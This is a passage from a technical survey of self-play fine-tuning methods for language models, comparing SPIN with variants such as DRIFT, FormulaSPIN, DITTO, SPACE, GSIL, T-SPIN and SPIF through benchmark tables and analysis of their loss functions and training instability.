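On MT-Bench, where a strong language model grades answers to open-ended questions out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds. Among three reasoning tasks in the BIG-Bench collection, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on causal judgment and 1.6 on formal fallacies, but fell by 1.6 on sports questions.

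The DPO model in the table started from the same SFT model and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN came within about half a point of it after one round and passed it after two, without any new data. The model also seems to learn partly different things from the two methods, since running DPO after four rounds of SPIN added another 0.89 points, mostly from higher scores on TruthfulQA and WinoGrande.

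### More data, more passes and more rounds

Chen and colleagues ran one pass of the first round on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 pairs to test the effect of dataset size. The average score improved with each increase.

Extra passes over the first round's pairs did no harm, but they never matched the results of a second round. This comparison somewhat favors the second round, which had twice as many pairs, though half of those came from the first round.

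*DRIFT*, a 2026 paper by Liao, Song and Lu on a SPIN variant for summarization, reports the same pattern, and the method as described there does not have that difference. The model scored 47.3 after the first round on a measure of word overlap with the reference summaries. Three more passes over the same rollouts left the score between 47.3 and 47.5, while three more rounds with new rollouts raised it to 48.7.

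### The expert was another language model

Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human-generated, although OpenAI models wrote them. SPIN therefore still relied on a stronger model in this experiment, though not for preference labels. Part of the gain probably comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

Distillation alone can't explain SPIN's advantage over SFT, however, because SFT distills the same answers and another pass of it lowered the score. The experiment shows that SPIN improved the model more than SFT did using the same teacher's answers. Both SPIN and DPO relied on an OpenAI model, SPIN for its answers and DPO for its labels, so neither relied on self-improvement alone.

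### Smaller gains on newer models

Li and colleagues compared SPIN with SFT on three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaging over five random seeds. The last column is the mean of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Training | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 54.46 | 68.58 | 69.68 | 66.80 | 64.88 |
| | SPIN, 1 round | 53.84 | 68.10 | 67.98 | 66.06 | 64.00 |
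| | SPIN, 2 rounds | 54.58 | 67.90 | 68.10 | 67.13 | 64.43 |
| | SPIN, 3 rounds | 55.12 | 68.06 | 68.32 | 67.61 | 64.78 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 54.24 | 54.08 | 76.11 | 72.77 | 64.30 |
| | SPIN, 1 round | 54.21 | 54.11 | 75.52 | 72.93 | 64.19 |
| | SPIN, 2 rounds | 54.52 | 54.40 | 75.39 | 73.14 | 64.36 |
| | SPIN, 3 rounds | 54.60 | 54.38 | 75.47 | 73.42 | 64.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT | 59.02 | 77.76 | 82.54 | 73.82 | 73.29 |
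| | SPIN, 1 round | 59.24 | 77.36 | 82.11 | 73.18 | 72.97 |
| | SPIN, 2 rounds | 59.43 | 77.84 | 82.70 | 73.78 | 73.44 |
| | SPIN, 3 rounds | 59.80 | 77.96 | 82.62 | 73.02 | 73.35 |

After one round, SPIN trailed SFT on all three models. After three rounds, it trailed by 0.1 points on Qwen3-4B and led by 0.2 on Mistral-7B and 0.1 on Qwen3-14B. In a separate test on GSM8K, three rounds of SPIN beat SFT by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B.

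These results contradict the original ones less than they seem to. The table leaves out GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where SPIN had gained most. On the other four benchmarks, the original gain was 1.7 points, not 5. The baseline also differs. Chen and colleagues ran SPIN after SFT, whereas Li and colleagues appear to have run SPIN and SFT from the same starting model, which tests whether SPIN can replace SFT.

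The newer models may also have had less to learn from UltraChat, a dataset from 2023. On Qwen3-14B, even SFT raised the mean by only 0.4 points.

### Spreadsheet formulas and images

SPIN-Diffusion extends SPIN from chat models to image generators. It treats an image from the dataset as the chosen example and the model's own image for the same caption as the rejected one.

In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) adapted SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas from questions in plain English. A program can measure how close the model has come to the expert answers by running its formulas and checking the results. Xie fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of 70,799 questions with reference formulas, first with SFT and then with four rounds of a modified SPIN called FormulaSPIN.

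| Training | Same formula as the reference | Same result as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| SFT, three more passes | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| DPO with some labels from GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| FormulaSPIN, 1 round | 70.1% | 82.5% |
| FormulaSPIN, 2 rounds | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| FormulaSPIN, 3 rounds | 74.1% | 86.9% |
| FormulaSPIN, 4 rounds | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Accuracy levelled off after three or four rounds. On a second benchmark, built from real spreadsheets, the share of exact matches reached 69.1% in the fourth round and stayed within 0.2 points of that afterwards. As in the original SPIN recipe, the fourth round used a lower learning rate and a $\lambda$ of 5, which may explain some of the flattening on the first benchmark.

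The model plateaued before reaching the limit set by the expert data. A model that had matched the experts would get the reference result nearly every time, but even on the training questions, about 12% of the formulas generated for the fourth round gave a different result or failed to run. Li and colleagues' own SPIN variant leveled off after three of six rounds, which they interpreted as the upper limit of imitation, but the formula results show that training can stall well before that limit.

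### Why a model cannot keep improving past its experts

The limit follows from the objective, since training converges when the model matches $p_{\text{data}}$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits performance. If a model is already better than its experts, the loss pulls it back towards them.

Suppose a prompt has one right answer and one wrong answer, and experts give the right one 80% of the time. The second and third columns below show how often a pair contains one answer of each kind. The values in the last two columns come from the formula for an exact round of SPIN.

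| Model right before the round | Expert right, rollout wrong | Rollout right, expert wrong | Model right after, $\lambda=1$ | Model right after, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 80% | 64% |

The third column gives the share of pairs that SPIN labels wrongly. For the weakest model, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one, and training helps. When the model is as good as the experts, correct and wrong labels are equally common and their effects cancel. For the strongest model, wrong labels are more than twice as common as correct ones, and a round with $\lambda=1$ lowers its accuracy from 90% to 80%.

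With $\lambda=0.5$, a round overshoots the experts and takes the weakest model to 94%. A model can beat its experts for a while by giving their usual answer more consistently than they do. But overshooting exaggerates any difference between the experts and the model, even where the model was better, so the strongest model ends up well below the experts.

### How common wrong labels are

In Xie's data, 71.4% of the model's first-round formulas were identical to the reference, and 83.9% gave the same result. Identical pairs have no effect on training because their two log-ratio rewards always cancel, so only the other 28.6% of pairs could change the model. In 44% of these (12.5% of all pairs), the loss penalized a formula that gave the same result as the reference. By the fourth round, this share had risen from 44% to 51%.

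To build training data for the DPO baseline, Xie preferred the reference formula whenever its result differed from that of the model's formula, and asked GPT-4.1 to choose when the results agreed. The model's formula was judged better in 28.8% of the resulting pairs. Xie also inspected 500 reference formulas by hand and found that about 18% could have been shorter or more idiomatic.

These labels can also contradict each other. For one question, the reference may be `SUM(A1:A5)` and the rollout `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`, and for another it may be the other way round. Training then favors each form on one question and penalizes it on the other. Standard SPIN still ended above SFT on this task, with 70.6% exact matches, but below its own second-round score.

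Open-ended answers have no such test, so the rate of wrong labels in chat data is harder to measure. That rate presumably rises as the trained model approaches or exceeds the quality of the model that wrote the demonstrations.

### Giving correct rollouts less weight

FormulaSPIN deals with these pairs by running every rollout. If the rollout is identical to the reference or fails to run, the pair gets a weight of zero. If the rollout gives the wrong result, the weight is 1. If it gives the right result in a different form, the weight is

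$$0.25\times\frac{n_{\text{same}}}{n_{\text{same}}+n_{\text{different}}}$$

where $n_{\text{same}}$ counts the non-identical rollouts with the reference result and $n_{\text{different}}$ counts those with another result. Xie wanted the weight to start low, while the model still made many real errors, and to grow as stylistic differences became the main thing left to learn.

With this weight set to zero throughout, the model got the reference result 86.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% with the changing weight, and matched the exact formula 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.9%. Penalizing correct alternative formulas therefore helped almost entirely by making the model match the reference's style more closely.

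The benefit of changing the weight is less clear. The paper's rollout counts imply that the weight rose only from about 0.13 to 0.14 over the four rounds. Yet the changing weight beat a fixed weight of 0.10 by 2.6 points on exact matches, which is surprisingly large for such a small difference in weight.

A weight of zero also changes the target of training from matching the experts' distribution to producing formulas with the same results. The expert data still sets a limit, because a reference formula with a wrong result still counts as correct. This filtering also needs an answer checker, which most chat tasks lack. A developer who has one could even let it choose the winner of each pair.

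### Masking text that both answers share

DRIFT addresses a different weakness of SPIN's labels, which apply to whole responses. If a rollout is mostly right but contains one error, the loss still treats all of it as the rejected response. DRIFT finds the longest common subsequence of the expert's and the model's answers (the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed) and leaves those tokens out of the loss. If the expert's summary reads "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" and the model's reads "The meeting is on Thursday at noon", only the two weekdays remain in the loss.

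Even without masking, tokens before the first difference between the two answers cancel out of SPIN's margin, because they appear in the same context and so have equal log-ratios. After that point the contexts differ, so shared words such as "at noon" have different log-ratios in the two answers. The loss then pushes their probability up in one answer and down in the other, which masking prevents.

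DRIFT adds a second loss that rewards the model for giving each word of the expert answer a high probability at some position, no matter which. Liao, Song and Lu tested the combination on five summarization datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Scores are averages of ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference.

| Method | Start (after SFT) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
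|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 44.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 44.9 |
| DRIFT | 44.0 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 48.7 |

A second pass of SFT lowered the score to 43.7, so standard SPIN beat SFT here as well. In the first round, DRIFT scored 46.5 without masking and 47.0 without the second loss, which suggests masking contributed more. Scores on general benchmarks changed little.

ROUGE-1 favors DRIFT because it counts words that match the reference, and DRIFT's second loss trains the model to use those words. The results therefore don't show that people would prefer the summaries. Masking also doesn't correct wrong labels. If the meeting was actually on Thursday, the loss on the example above still lowers the probability of the correct day, and the loss affects nothing else because the shared text is masked.

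### Ranking a few demonstrations above everything else

DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) also treats the expert as the winner of every comparison, but this is usually justified for its task. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten examples, and that person's own text is almost by definition the best answer.

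DITTO starts with a short run of SFT on the examples. It then samples ten responses to each prompt, repeats this at intervals during training, and keeps the old samples. Together these form a ranking:

$$\text{demonstrations}\;\succ\;p_t\;\succ\;p_{t-1}\;\succ\;\dots\;\succ\;p_0$$

Each training batch draws its pairs from this ranking. In 70% of the pairs, a demonstration is preferred to a response from the current model. In 20%, a demonstration is preferred to an older response, and in 10%, a newer response is preferred to an older one. Using the last group assumes that the model improves over time. The loss is ordinary DPO, and the reference model stays fixed at the SFT model.

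The main test used seven training texts from each of 20 authors. GPT-4 compared the outputs of two methods with a real text by the author and picked the closer match. The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct unless the table lists another. Each figure is a method's average win rate against the other methods.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
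| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | 56.8% |

DITTO led SFT by 11.7 points and SPIN by 20.2. The paper's text also gives the lead over SPIN as 9.3 points, but its table supports the larger figure. In a smaller study that did not include SPIN, 16 people each supplied four demonstration emails and then compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%.

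SPIN did worse than SFT in this test, the opposite of the original result, probably because the dataset was tiny and SPIN replaces its reference model every round. Replacing the reference limits how far the model can drift in each step but not in total, as a fixed reference would. When Shaikh and colleagues made DITTO update its reference model in the same way, its win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%, the largest drop from any change they tried. The win rate fell to 57.3% when they sampled all the responses at the start, to 63.6% when they removed comparisons with older responses, and to 68.1% when they removed comparisons between model versions.

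### Can DITTO exceed its demonstrators?

Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can outperform the people it learns from. Let $J(p)=\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$ be the RLHF objective and $p^*$ the policy that maximizes it. As in the derivation of DPO, any other policy falls short of the maximum by its divergence from $p^*$:

$$J(p)=J(p^*)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

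Writing out $J$ for DITTO's trained model $\hat p$ and solving for its average reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[r]=J(p^*)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p^*)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The DITTO lemma guarantees that the model beats the demonstrations if the right-hand side, which is the model's average reward, is larger than the demonstrations' average reward. This condition only restates the conclusion. The lemma does not show when DITTO would meet this condition, and it does not depend on how DITTO trains.

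The argument also conflicts with the paper's earlier assumption that the demonstrations come from the policy with the highest possible average reward. No model can exceed such an expert on average. It could only beat a small set of demonstrations that happened to fall below the expert's average.

Learning from ranked examples is a more plausible way to outperform the demonstrator. Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner inferred a reward from demonstrations ranked by quality, then outperformed the best of them. DITTO's comparisons between model versions could in principle serve the same purpose as that ranking. However, DITTO always ranks the demonstrations above the model's outputs, and its experiments measure how closely those outputs resemble the author's writing, so they could not detect a model that wrote better than the author.

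### Learning the surface of expert answers

SPIN's best scoring function is the log-odds that a response came from the expert rather than the model. Any feature that is more typical of expert responses therefore raises the score, whether or not it makes an answer better. These features could include length, formatting and stock phrases, which may be easier to learn than accuracy.

The sample answers in Chen and colleagues' paper include a small example of this. In two questions about English towns, the expert answers write "southampton" and "horsham" without capitals, apparently a flaw in the dataset. The SFT model capitalized both names. After one round of SPIN, it wrote both in lower case, along with "west sussex" and "novartis". Two examples are not much evidence, but in both, capitalization distinguished the model's answers from the expert's before SPIN and no longer did afterward.

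The model's answer about Horsham grew from 63 words after SFT to 105 after one round, then shrank to 75 after three. It was still further from the expert's 47 words than it had been after SFT. Chen and colleagues note that after the first round, answers typically became more concise and closer to the expert's.

Other changes affected correctness as well as style. One prompt included directions that gave different addresses for sign-in and the lecture hall, and asked whether the two places were the same. The SFT model wrongly answered yes. After one round, the model still answered yes and invented a story about the institute changing its name. It answered correctly after two rounds, and more concisely after three.

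DITTO shows that training a model to imitate a person's style can affect its other abilities. Some models trained on a person's emails and posts refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues had stored the changes to each model in a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, so they could restore its coding ability by switching the adapter off for programming requests.

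## Instability over repeated rounds and the losses proposed to cure it

The average score of Chen and colleagues' model rose in each of their four rounds, but later experiments with more rounds or other models found that SPIN's scores can fall again. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran SPIN from two starting models for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang and colleagues), by part of the same team, repeated one of these runs but averaged scores over a slightly different set of ten benchmarks.

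| SPIN run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, *SPACE* | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B, *SPACE* | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, *Triplets* | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

All three runs peaked in the third round, numbered iteration 2 in the papers, then lost 0.5 to 1.0 points over the next two rounds.

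The three matching curves are weaker evidence than they seem. The two Zephyr-7B runs are not independent, because their third-round scores are identical on all eight benchmarks the papers share. After that round they diverge. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, SPIN's score fell from 14.5 to 11.8 in one paper and rose to 22.9 in the other. On Mistral-7B, almost three quarters of the late decline comes from GSM8K, where the score had already swung from 38.3 to 32.9 and back up to 40.3. The tables give no range over repeated runs. The SPIN baselines also appear to have used only the latest model's rollouts, whereas Chen and colleagues mixed in older ones for stability.

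Other teams have also seen SPIN's scores fall in later rounds. SPIN lost 1.2 points in its fourth round in the DRIFT experiments on summarization, and it ended below its second-round score in Xie's experiments on spreadsheet formulas. The decline is probably real, but it is small and noisy.

### The vanishing-gap argument

Both papers attribute the instability to SPIN's loss. As the model improves, its rollouts come to resemble the expert answers. Once a rollout $y'$ equals the expert answer $y$, the margin inside the loss is zero for any weights. The loss is then constant, so every policy minimizes it and training becomes unstable.

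When the two responses in a pair are identical, the loss on that pair is $\log 2$ for every policy. With a linear loss, the average loss is also the same for every policy when the model's distribution matches the experts', because the average scores of expert answers and rollouts then cancel.

SPIN's loss is logistic, however, and a model whose distribution matches the experts' can still give a different answer from the expert on a particular occasion. When the distributions match, Theorem 5.2 applies, and the current model, $p_t$, minimizes the loss. The logistic loss is also strictly convex, so by Jensen's inequality another policy can match this minimum only if every margin is zero, which means that its log-ratio to $p_t$ is the same for all responses. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, that log-ratio must be zero, so $p_t$ is the only distribution that minimizes the loss.

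Suppose the experts and the model each give one of two answers with equal probability. If the policy moves to 80% and 20%, with $\lambda=1$, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.805.

Two slips in *SPACE* hide this. First, *SPACE* writes SPIN's loss as a difference of two losses, $\ell(\cdot)-\ell(\cdot)$, but SPIN takes the loss of a difference. The printed version really would be constant when the distributions match. Second, the proof that SPACE stays at the expert distribution replaces "the distributions match" with $y=y'$. This is harmless for SPACE, which scores each response separately, but it gives the wrong answer for SPIN, which scores pairs.

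A constant loss would not explain falling scores anyway. It has no slope, so gradient descent would leave the model where it was.

The argument does contain some truth when $\lambda$ is small. Write $r=\log(p_\theta/p_t)$ for the log-ratio without $\lambda$. Near the matching point, SPIN's expected loss is approximately

$$\log 2+\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(r)$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the minimum is a hundred times flatter than with $\lambda=1$, and in the example the loss rises only to 0.694. The average gradient back towards the minimum shrinks with $\lambda^2$, but the random gradient from each pair shrinks only with $\lambda$, so noise dominates near the target when $\lambda$ is small. *SPACE* uses the RMSProp optimizer, which makes this worse by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients, so that even weak gradients produce steps of normal size.

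### What one pair per prompt changes

Theorem 5.2 is about averages over all possible data, but an actual dataset has only one expert answer per prompt. Suppose a model already matches the experts, and a prompt has two equally good and equally common answers, A and B, of which the dataset contains only A. If the model samples B, the loss trains it to prefer A over B. With unlimited data, B would be the expert answer just as often, but here no other example on the same prompt offsets the preference for A. With $\lambda=0.1$, the pair keeps a noticeable weight until the gap in log-probability has widened by about 40, which is enough to eliminate B. In the next round the model samples A, so the two answers in the pair are identical and training on them does not restore B.

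On a finite dataset, a sufficiently flexible model thus stops changing only when it reproduces the dataset's answers verbatim. The gap vanishes at that point for the reason the two papers give. When answers are short, as with Xie's formulas, many rollouts are identical to the reference, but a long chat answer is very unlikely to match it exactly.

The measurements are also more consistent with overfitting than with a vanishing gap. Wang and colleagues saw the margin between expert answers and rollouts grow in SPIN's first round and in each of the three rounds they plotted for their own method, SPACE. These margins come from training, so they may have grown because the model memorized the pairs, not because its new responses were still easy to recognize. Either way, the model had a strong training signal, though some of it was probably noise.

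### Expert answers that lose probability

Another problem is that the margin can grow while the reward of the expert answers falls. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, tracked SPIN's rewards while training on only the chosen answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The average reward of these expert answers fell below zero and kept falling. The margin grew only because the rollouts' reward fell faster. The *SPACE* experiments show the same pattern in SPIN's first round.

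This fall in the expert answers' probability is the likelihood displacement seen in DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and linked it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations.

The gradient shows how both probabilities can fall. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the expert answer and the rollout. A small training step on this pair changes them roughly in proportion to

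$$\Delta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\|g\|^2-g\cdot g'\qquad\qquad\Delta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\propto g\cdot g'-\|g'\|^2$$

If the gradients are orthogonal, $g\cdot g'=0$, the expert answer gains probability and the rollout loses it. But two answers to the same prompt often share vocabulary and format, so $g\cdot g'$ tends to be positive. The expert answer loses probability whenever $g\cdot g'$ exceeds $\|g\|^2$. For example, if $g$ has length 1, $g'$ has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, then $g\cdot g'=1.5$. The expert answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 units and the rollout's by −7.5. The gap still widens by 7, so the loss falls.

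This requires the rollout to have the larger gradient, which is unlikely at first because the model tends to sample high-probability tokens, which have small gradients. For a token with probability 0.9, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit (the raw score behind the probability) is 0.1. Once training has lowered the probability to 0.01, the derivative is 0.99. Lowering the rollout's probability therefore becomes easier during training, while raising the expert answer's becomes harder. Updates from other pairs can add to the fall, as in DPO.

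SPIN's reward can obscure a cumulative drop in the probability of expert answers, because it compares the policy only with the latest model and so restarts at zero each round. If an expert answer loses 5 units of log-probability in each of three rounds, it ends up about three million times less likely, but each round's reward reflects only that round's loss. SPIN does have one safeguard that DPO on fixed pairs lacks. The lost probability goes to other responses, and if these are common enough, SPIN samples some of them in the next round and trains against them.

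### Scoring each response separately

Two papers arrived at nearly the same repair. Xiao and colleagues called theirs generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL). In its basic form the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\ell\big(r(x,y)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim p_t}\big[\ell\big(-r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where $r$ is again the log-ratio without $\lambda$. The model acts as a classifier that labels each response as expert or generated, without seeing the other response in the pair. The expert answer must have a positive log-ratio and the rollout a negative one.

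If the expert answer in a pair loses 5 units of log-probability and the rollout loses 20, SPIN's loss with $\lambda=0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The loss above rises from 1.39 to 5.0, almost entirely because the expert answer became less likely.

SPACE (Self-PlAy via Noise Contrastive Estimation) uses this same loss when there is one rollout per expert answer. Noise-contrastive estimation learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise, and SPACE uses the model's own rollouts as the noise. Wang and colleagues describe SPACE as the first to use the technique in self-play fine-tuning and do not cite GSIL, which appeared a year earlier. GSIL is also more general, because it allows other classification losses and replaces $r$ with $\beta r+\gamma$, where $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ gives the expert answers extra weight.

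In theory, SPACE has less of an advantage over SPIN than its designers suggest. An exact round of SPACE takes the model straight to $p_{\text{data}}$, but so does an exact round of SPIN with $\lambda=1$. Near the matching point, the SPACE loss and the SPIN loss with $\lambda=1$ both rise by about $\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(r)$. Part of SPACE's stability may therefore come from its larger $\lambda$, and a SPIN run with $\lambda=1$ would help separate the effect of $\lambda$ from that of the loss. In practice, SPACE and GSIL penalize a fall in both probabilities, while a pairwise loss does not.

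The reward measurements support this. Under GSIL, the expert answers' reward rose and stayed positive with all the losses that Xiao and colleagues tried. Under SPACE, it rose in the first round and then stayed near zero in the next two. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had found the expert distribution and was exploring nearby. But the margins kept growing, so later rounds may instead have mostly made rollouts less likely without making expert answers more likely.

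SPACE's average score rose in every round. On Mistral-7B it went from 48.4 to 50.2, 51.5, 51.8, 52.0 and 52.4, and on Zephyr-7B from 44.9 to 47.4, 48.1, 48.5, 48.7 and 49.0. SPIN's best score, in the third round, was 2.5 points lower on Mistral-7B but 0.2 points lower on Zephyr-7B. More than half of SPACE's final lead of 3.9 points on Mistral-7B comes from GSM8K and IFEval.

GSIL's results come from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, and start from the Zephyr SFT model. HumanEval is a test of programming.

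| Benchmark | SFT | SPIN | GSIL, 1 round | GSIL, 2 rounds | GSIL, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.82 | 31.70 | 36.58 | 39.27 | 42.15 |
| GSM8K | 28.13 | 28.63 | 31.84 | 31.95 | 30.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.35 | 53.98 | 55.43 | 56.73 | 57.81 |
| MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.47 | 6.89 | 6.91 | 6.97 |

GSIL led most clearly on programming, where small departures from a correct answer can matter a lot. Its GSM8K score fell in the third round, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting. The table has only one SPIN result per benchmark, so it cannot show whether GSIL is more stable than SPIN from round to round. In a separate test on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 rated answers from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with GSIL above the dataset's chosen answers about 60% of the time.

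With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the KLIEP loss in one GSIL variant averages $-r$ over expert answers and $e^{r}$ over rollouts. Since $e^r=p_\theta/p_t$, the exact average over rollouts is always one, which leaves only the SFT loss. Yet this variant scored 36.0 on HumanEval, against 26.8 for SFT. The improvement must come from something outside the exact formula, such as a smaller $\beta$, the finite sample of rollouts or differences in training.

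Neither method solves the problem of having only one expert answer per prompt. Wang and colleagues tried generating more rollouts per prompt. Using three raised SPACE's first-round average from 50.2 to 51.3, but by the third round both settings averaged 51.8. Using seven did slightly worse than three in every round and nearly quadrupled the training time. More rollouts provide a better sample of the model's answers but don't show which other answers an expert might have given.

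### When the higher reward goes to the less likely answer

In the second round of SPIN on Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues found that expert answers had higher rewards than rollouts but lower log-likelihoods. In nearly half of the samples, the answer with the higher reward was the less likely one. They consider this a mismatch because the model generates text according to its probabilities, not its rewards.

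Some mismatch between reward and likelihood is unavoidable. Suppose an expert answer starts with a log-probability of −200 and a rollout with −100. Training raises the first by 5 and lowers the second by 20. With $\lambda=0.1$, the rewards are 0.5 and −2, so the expert answer has the higher reward, but its log-probability is still 75 lower. The rollout started with a higher log-probability because it was sampled from the model. Length also affects the comparison, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. A high reward with a low likelihood is therefore compatible with successful training, but a falling expert reward is more worrying.

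T-SPIN, the method introduced in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, removes the reference model and adds a third response, $y_0$, which comes from the initial model $p_0$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to prefer the expert answer to the current rollout. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, trains it to prefer the current rollout to the old one, and is meant to keep the loss informative when the gap in the first term closes. The main experiments used $\alpha=1$, with $\beta=0$ in the first round (when the current and initial models are the same) and 0.1 afterwards.

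| Training on Zephyr-7B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the third response | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

T-SPIN improved in every round, and expert answers kept higher log-likelihoods than its rollouts. After two rounds on 50,000 examples, it scored higher than SFT on the same number of examples (40.65) and SFT on 200,000 (42.01). Most of its large gain in the second round came from IFEval, where its score rose from 7.0 to 27.0.

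The second row of the table counts against the vanishing-gap argument. This version has no other training signal once the gap between expert answers and rollouts closes, so if the argument were right, its scores should decline in late rounds, as SPIN's did. Instead they dipped in the second round and then stopped falling. The third response clearly improved the scores, but the ablation does not show that it did so by keeping the loss from becoming constant. Wang and colleagues also tested three responses with SPIN's reference model restored, which did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

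Removing the reference model has a theoretical cost, because $p_{\text{data}}$ is no longer a stopping point. The best scoring function for the first term is still $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus a constant, but the score is now $\alpha\log p_\theta$ itself. An exact round with only this term therefore gives

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

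If the model already matches the experts, the right-hand side is the same for every response, so the next model would give all of them equal probability. Suppose the experts and the model both split two answers 80% to 20%, and the initial model split them evenly. Without the third response, training a round to the exact minimum moves the model to 50% and 50%. With the third response at a weight of 0.1, the result is 54% and 46%. The measured scores show no such damage, presumably because actual rounds stop far short of the exact minimum, but they do not support the claim that the loss itself guarantees stability. T-SPIN's loss also still depends only on gaps, so all three responses could still become less probable.

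### Rewards without a limit

Li and colleagues focus on the size of the rewards. SPIN's loss does not limit the log-ratio, and they found that the norm of its gradient began near $10^4$ and then collapsed to about $10^{-4}$.

SPIN's gradient probably disappeared because the model had separated its training pairs almost perfectly, which is the opposite of a vanishing gap. The logistic loss gives a pair the weight $\sigma(-z)$, which shrinks as the margin $z$ grows. If this weight alone made the gradient fall by a factor of $10^8$, the margin would have to reach about 19. With $\lambda=0.1$, that means a change of about 190 in the log-probability of one answer relative to the other, which is possible for answers of a few hundred tokens.

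Their alternative, SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning), gives the rewards fixed targets:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\big(\lambda r-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\Big[\big(\lambda r+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\big]$$

The last average covers expert answers and rollouts together. The experiments used $c=2$, so the target is 0.5 for expert answers and −0.5 for rollouts. Without the last term, the ideal reward for a response is

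$$\frac1c\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-p_t(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+p_t(y\mid x)}$$

which always lies between the two targets. For an answer that experts give 99 times as often as the model, this is 0.49, compared with $\log 99\approx4.6$ for SPIN's best scoring function. The squared loss corresponds to a mixed χ² divergence, as in SPPO. Like SPACE, SPIF scores each response separately, so it also penalizes a fall in the expert answer's probability.

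SPIF's gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100, but its starting value is not comparable with SPIN's. SPIF used $\lambda=0.001$, while SPIN's official settings use 0.1 in the early rounds, and this difference alone makes SPIN's gradient 100 times larger at the start of a round. The later collapse of SPIN's gradient is more informative, but DPO is also supposed to produce small gradients on pairs the model already ranks correctly. SPIN's average over four benchmarks changed by less than a point from one round to the next on each model, so its scores did not collapse with its gradient.

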